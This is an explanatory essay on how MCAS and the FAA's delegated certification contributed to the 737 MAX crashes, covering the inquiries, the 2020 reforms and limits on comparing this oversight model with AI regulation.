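The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software could move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

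After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) shows how MCAS changed during development. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft's handling near a stall was also unacceptable, and Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. JATR's chairman wrote that a "relatively benign" system had become a much more aggressive one.

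Boeing did not update its safety assessment after adding the low-speed function to MCAS. The assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, but Boeing added the function in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's engineers considered high speed the critical case and saw no need for a new analysis. They also didn't regard MCAS as novel, because a military tanker already used a version of it.

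The safety case relied heavily on the pilots. Boeing assumed they would correct each unwanted movement, so it concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would react within four seconds. But in a Boeing simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds and called the result "catastrophic", according to a September 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. Under Boeing's own design instructions, engineers were supposed to try to remove a hazard before relying on pilots to deal with it.

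### What the FAA's staff saw

At first the FAA let Boeing's delegated staff accept about 40% of the 737 Max's certification plans, which set out how a company will show that it meets the rules. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of them, including those that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA had originally kept the MCAS safety documents to review itself but later delegated those too.

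The documents that did reach the FAA were hard to use. Many were revised versions of paperwork for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several files. Some never mentioned that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, which left out some important assumptions and arrived too late to affect the design. JATR concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing may have briefed some of the engineers in person, but JATR could not find out what they were told.

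A separate FAA board decides what training pilots need for each aircraft. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so this board did not fully understand the system either. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. When the same fault occurred the day before, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit showed the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this for the next crew. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual but let the 737 MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS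 four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

### 45 federal staff and 1,500 Boeing staff

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500, or 33 for each federal employee. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. They covered five families of airliner, with two technical staff assigned to each.

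The 24 engineers both reviewed the work the FAA had kept and audited the work it had delegated. If they split their time equally, the office had the equivalent of 12 engineers to audit the work of 1,500 people, or one for every 125. A large ratio is normal under delegation, since the company's staff do the detailed work. The FAA could also call on specialists from other offices.

JATR concluded that staff shortages "may have contributed" to too few FAA specialists working on the 737 MAX. It also concluded that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects. The FAA had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. This gap is probably the strongest evidence of missing expertise, because such experts would have been the most likely to question Boeing's assumptions about pilots. JATR believed that closer FAA involvement in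 MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

### Causes other than missing expertise

The inquiries also found problems that extra federal engineers would not necessarily have solved.

| Problem | Main evidence | Would more FAA experts have helped? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | Few human factors specialists; some engineers with little experience | Yes | JATR |
| Poor communication | Scattered documents; Boeing procedures that discouraged direct contact with the FAA | Partly, because experts might have noticed what was missing | JATR |
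| Pressure on delegated engineers | Conflicting priorities inside Boeing | Only if the engineers felt safe talking to them | JATR |
| Withheld information | The simulator result of more than 10 seconds | Perhaps, if they had run their own test | House Transportation Committee |
| FAA managers siding with Boeing | Managers who overruled their own specialists | No | House Transportation Committee |

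One Boeing engineer, among the employees authorised to act for the FAA, had the expertise to see the danger. In 2016 he raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. His colleagues dismissed some of his concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA. The FAA (2022) included the same two faults in the list of safety issues in its summary of its review of the aircraft.

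Boeing's procedures made it harder for such an engineer to contact the FAA. He had to try to solve a problem inside the company first, and if he spoke to an FAA engineer directly, he had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that some delegated engineers also had a conflict of interest, because they could work on a design and then approve it for the FAA.

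Boeing was also under commercial pressure because it wanted to compete with Airbus's new A320neo without delays or extra costs. The FAA office interviewed delegated engineers and formally found undue pressure. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that both included allegations of such pressure.

Boeing did not tell the FAA about the slow reaction in the simulator. The House Transportation Committee called this inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share the result. Better regulatory expertise could have helped, since someone had to foresee that the FAA would need such results and write a rule requiring manufacturers to share them.

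The FAA did not always listen to the experts it had, and hiring more would not have changed how managers treated their advice. Several career officials documented cases in which managers overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's request. In another dispute, about a dozen FAA safety engineers and managers shared concerns about the 737 MAX's rudder cable, according to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

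The House report blamed "regulatory capture". The DOT Special Committee (2020), a panel of experts that advised the transportation secretary, was milder. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process but that some decades-old assumptions no longer held, according to AirlineRatings' *Bouquets and brickbats for Boeing special committee report*. The panel stressed that its review was not an official investigation. Criticism came from both parties. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that, even after the crashes, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again.

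The finding that everyone followed the process offers limited reassurance, because the rules let Boeing treat the 737 MAX as a modification of a 1967 design and assess only the parts that had changed or that the changes affected. JATR found that this approach did not adequately account for the combined effect of many small changes.

Together, the inquiries suggest that the FAA missed a chance to find the fault itself because it had too few engineers. Pressure and poor communication inside Boeing probably did more harm, because someone there had already found the fault.

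### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to Elias, the act made it unlawful to interfere with delegated engineers, for example by putting undue pressure on them. It also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. Manufacturers must now have formal systems for managing safety risks, and the FAA had to review its guidance on how pilots interact with aircraft.

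The act kept delegation. It includes provisions on training for the FAA's certification staff and restrictions on their employment, but it did not quickly change the number of federal staff. In September 2021 the Seattle office that mainly oversees Boeing had about 40 people, slightly fewer than JATR had counted two years earlier. The FAA later put more inspectors in Boeing's factories. They can check how Boeing builds aircraft, but they can't replace engineers who understand flight control software. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, has since told Congress that the agency expanded hiring of inspectors and engineers, with on-the-spot job offers and relocation incentives.

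The inspector general reported two months after the act passed, which was too early to judge its effects. The FAA still had no risk-based method for overseeing Boeing's delegated staff at that point, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) noted that the agency was still short of engineering resources. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the modified-aircraft rule that Boeing had used for the 737 MAX.

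In early 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's delegated staff were unclear about their mandate and feared retaliation for speaking up, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. Congress had banned interference more than three years earlier, but the ban evidently wasn't enough to reassure engineers whose careers still depended on Boeing.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX. That October the inspector general judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective" (AIN, *DOT IG*, 2024). The FAA was not using data to choose what to audit, and its audits were not comprehensive. The complaints that prompted the review again included undue pressure on Boeing staff (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024). However, the review covered manufacturing, so it offers little evidence on whether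 the FAA would now catch a design fault like the one in MCAS. Congress has since extended parts of the 2020 act and required yearly training for delegated staff, according to the FAA.

### How far the comparison goes

Aviation had much more settled standards than AI does. Federal rules set detailed requirements for large airliners, and the FAA can write special conditions when a design has an unusual feature the rules don't cover. AI regulators often have only a phrase such as "state of the art". But JATR warned that an aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe, because its systems can interact in ways the rules don't cover. This warning applies even more strongly to outside AI auditors, who may have only the developer's own framework to check against.

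Aviation also had a trained profession to recruit from. The FAA's certification service alone had more than twice as many people as the roughly 600 who worked on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025. With more money, the FAA could probably have hired enough experienced engineers within a few years. An AI regulator given the same money would have far fewer candidates.

The FAA's legal position was much stronger too. No airline could fly the 737 MAX until the agency had certified it, and the FAA could ground it afterwards. The EU can withdraw a frontier model from the market, but developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release one. The FAA also chose which tasks to delegate and could take them back. AI companies judge their own models without a regulator having delegated the task, and their engineers have no formal duty to act on a regulator's behalf.

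The FAA also had more time. Boeing applied for certification in June 2012 and received it in March 2017, whereas AI companies replace their frontier models every few months.

The 737 MAX is also an unusual case, and people study it because it went wrong. JATR put the recent worldwide record at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and many of the aircraft making those flights were certified under systems that relied on delegation. The MAX crashes don't show that letting a company's engineers do a regulator's work usually fails. Delegation may work much less well in AI, where regulators have no comparable record of accidents and safe operation from which to learn which company judgements they can trust.

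MCAS was also much easier to understand than a frontier model. An engineer who read the final version of its written requirements could have worked out what would happen if the sensor failed. No document describes everything a frontier model might do, so a regulator's experts could study the model for months and still miss a dangerous behaviour.
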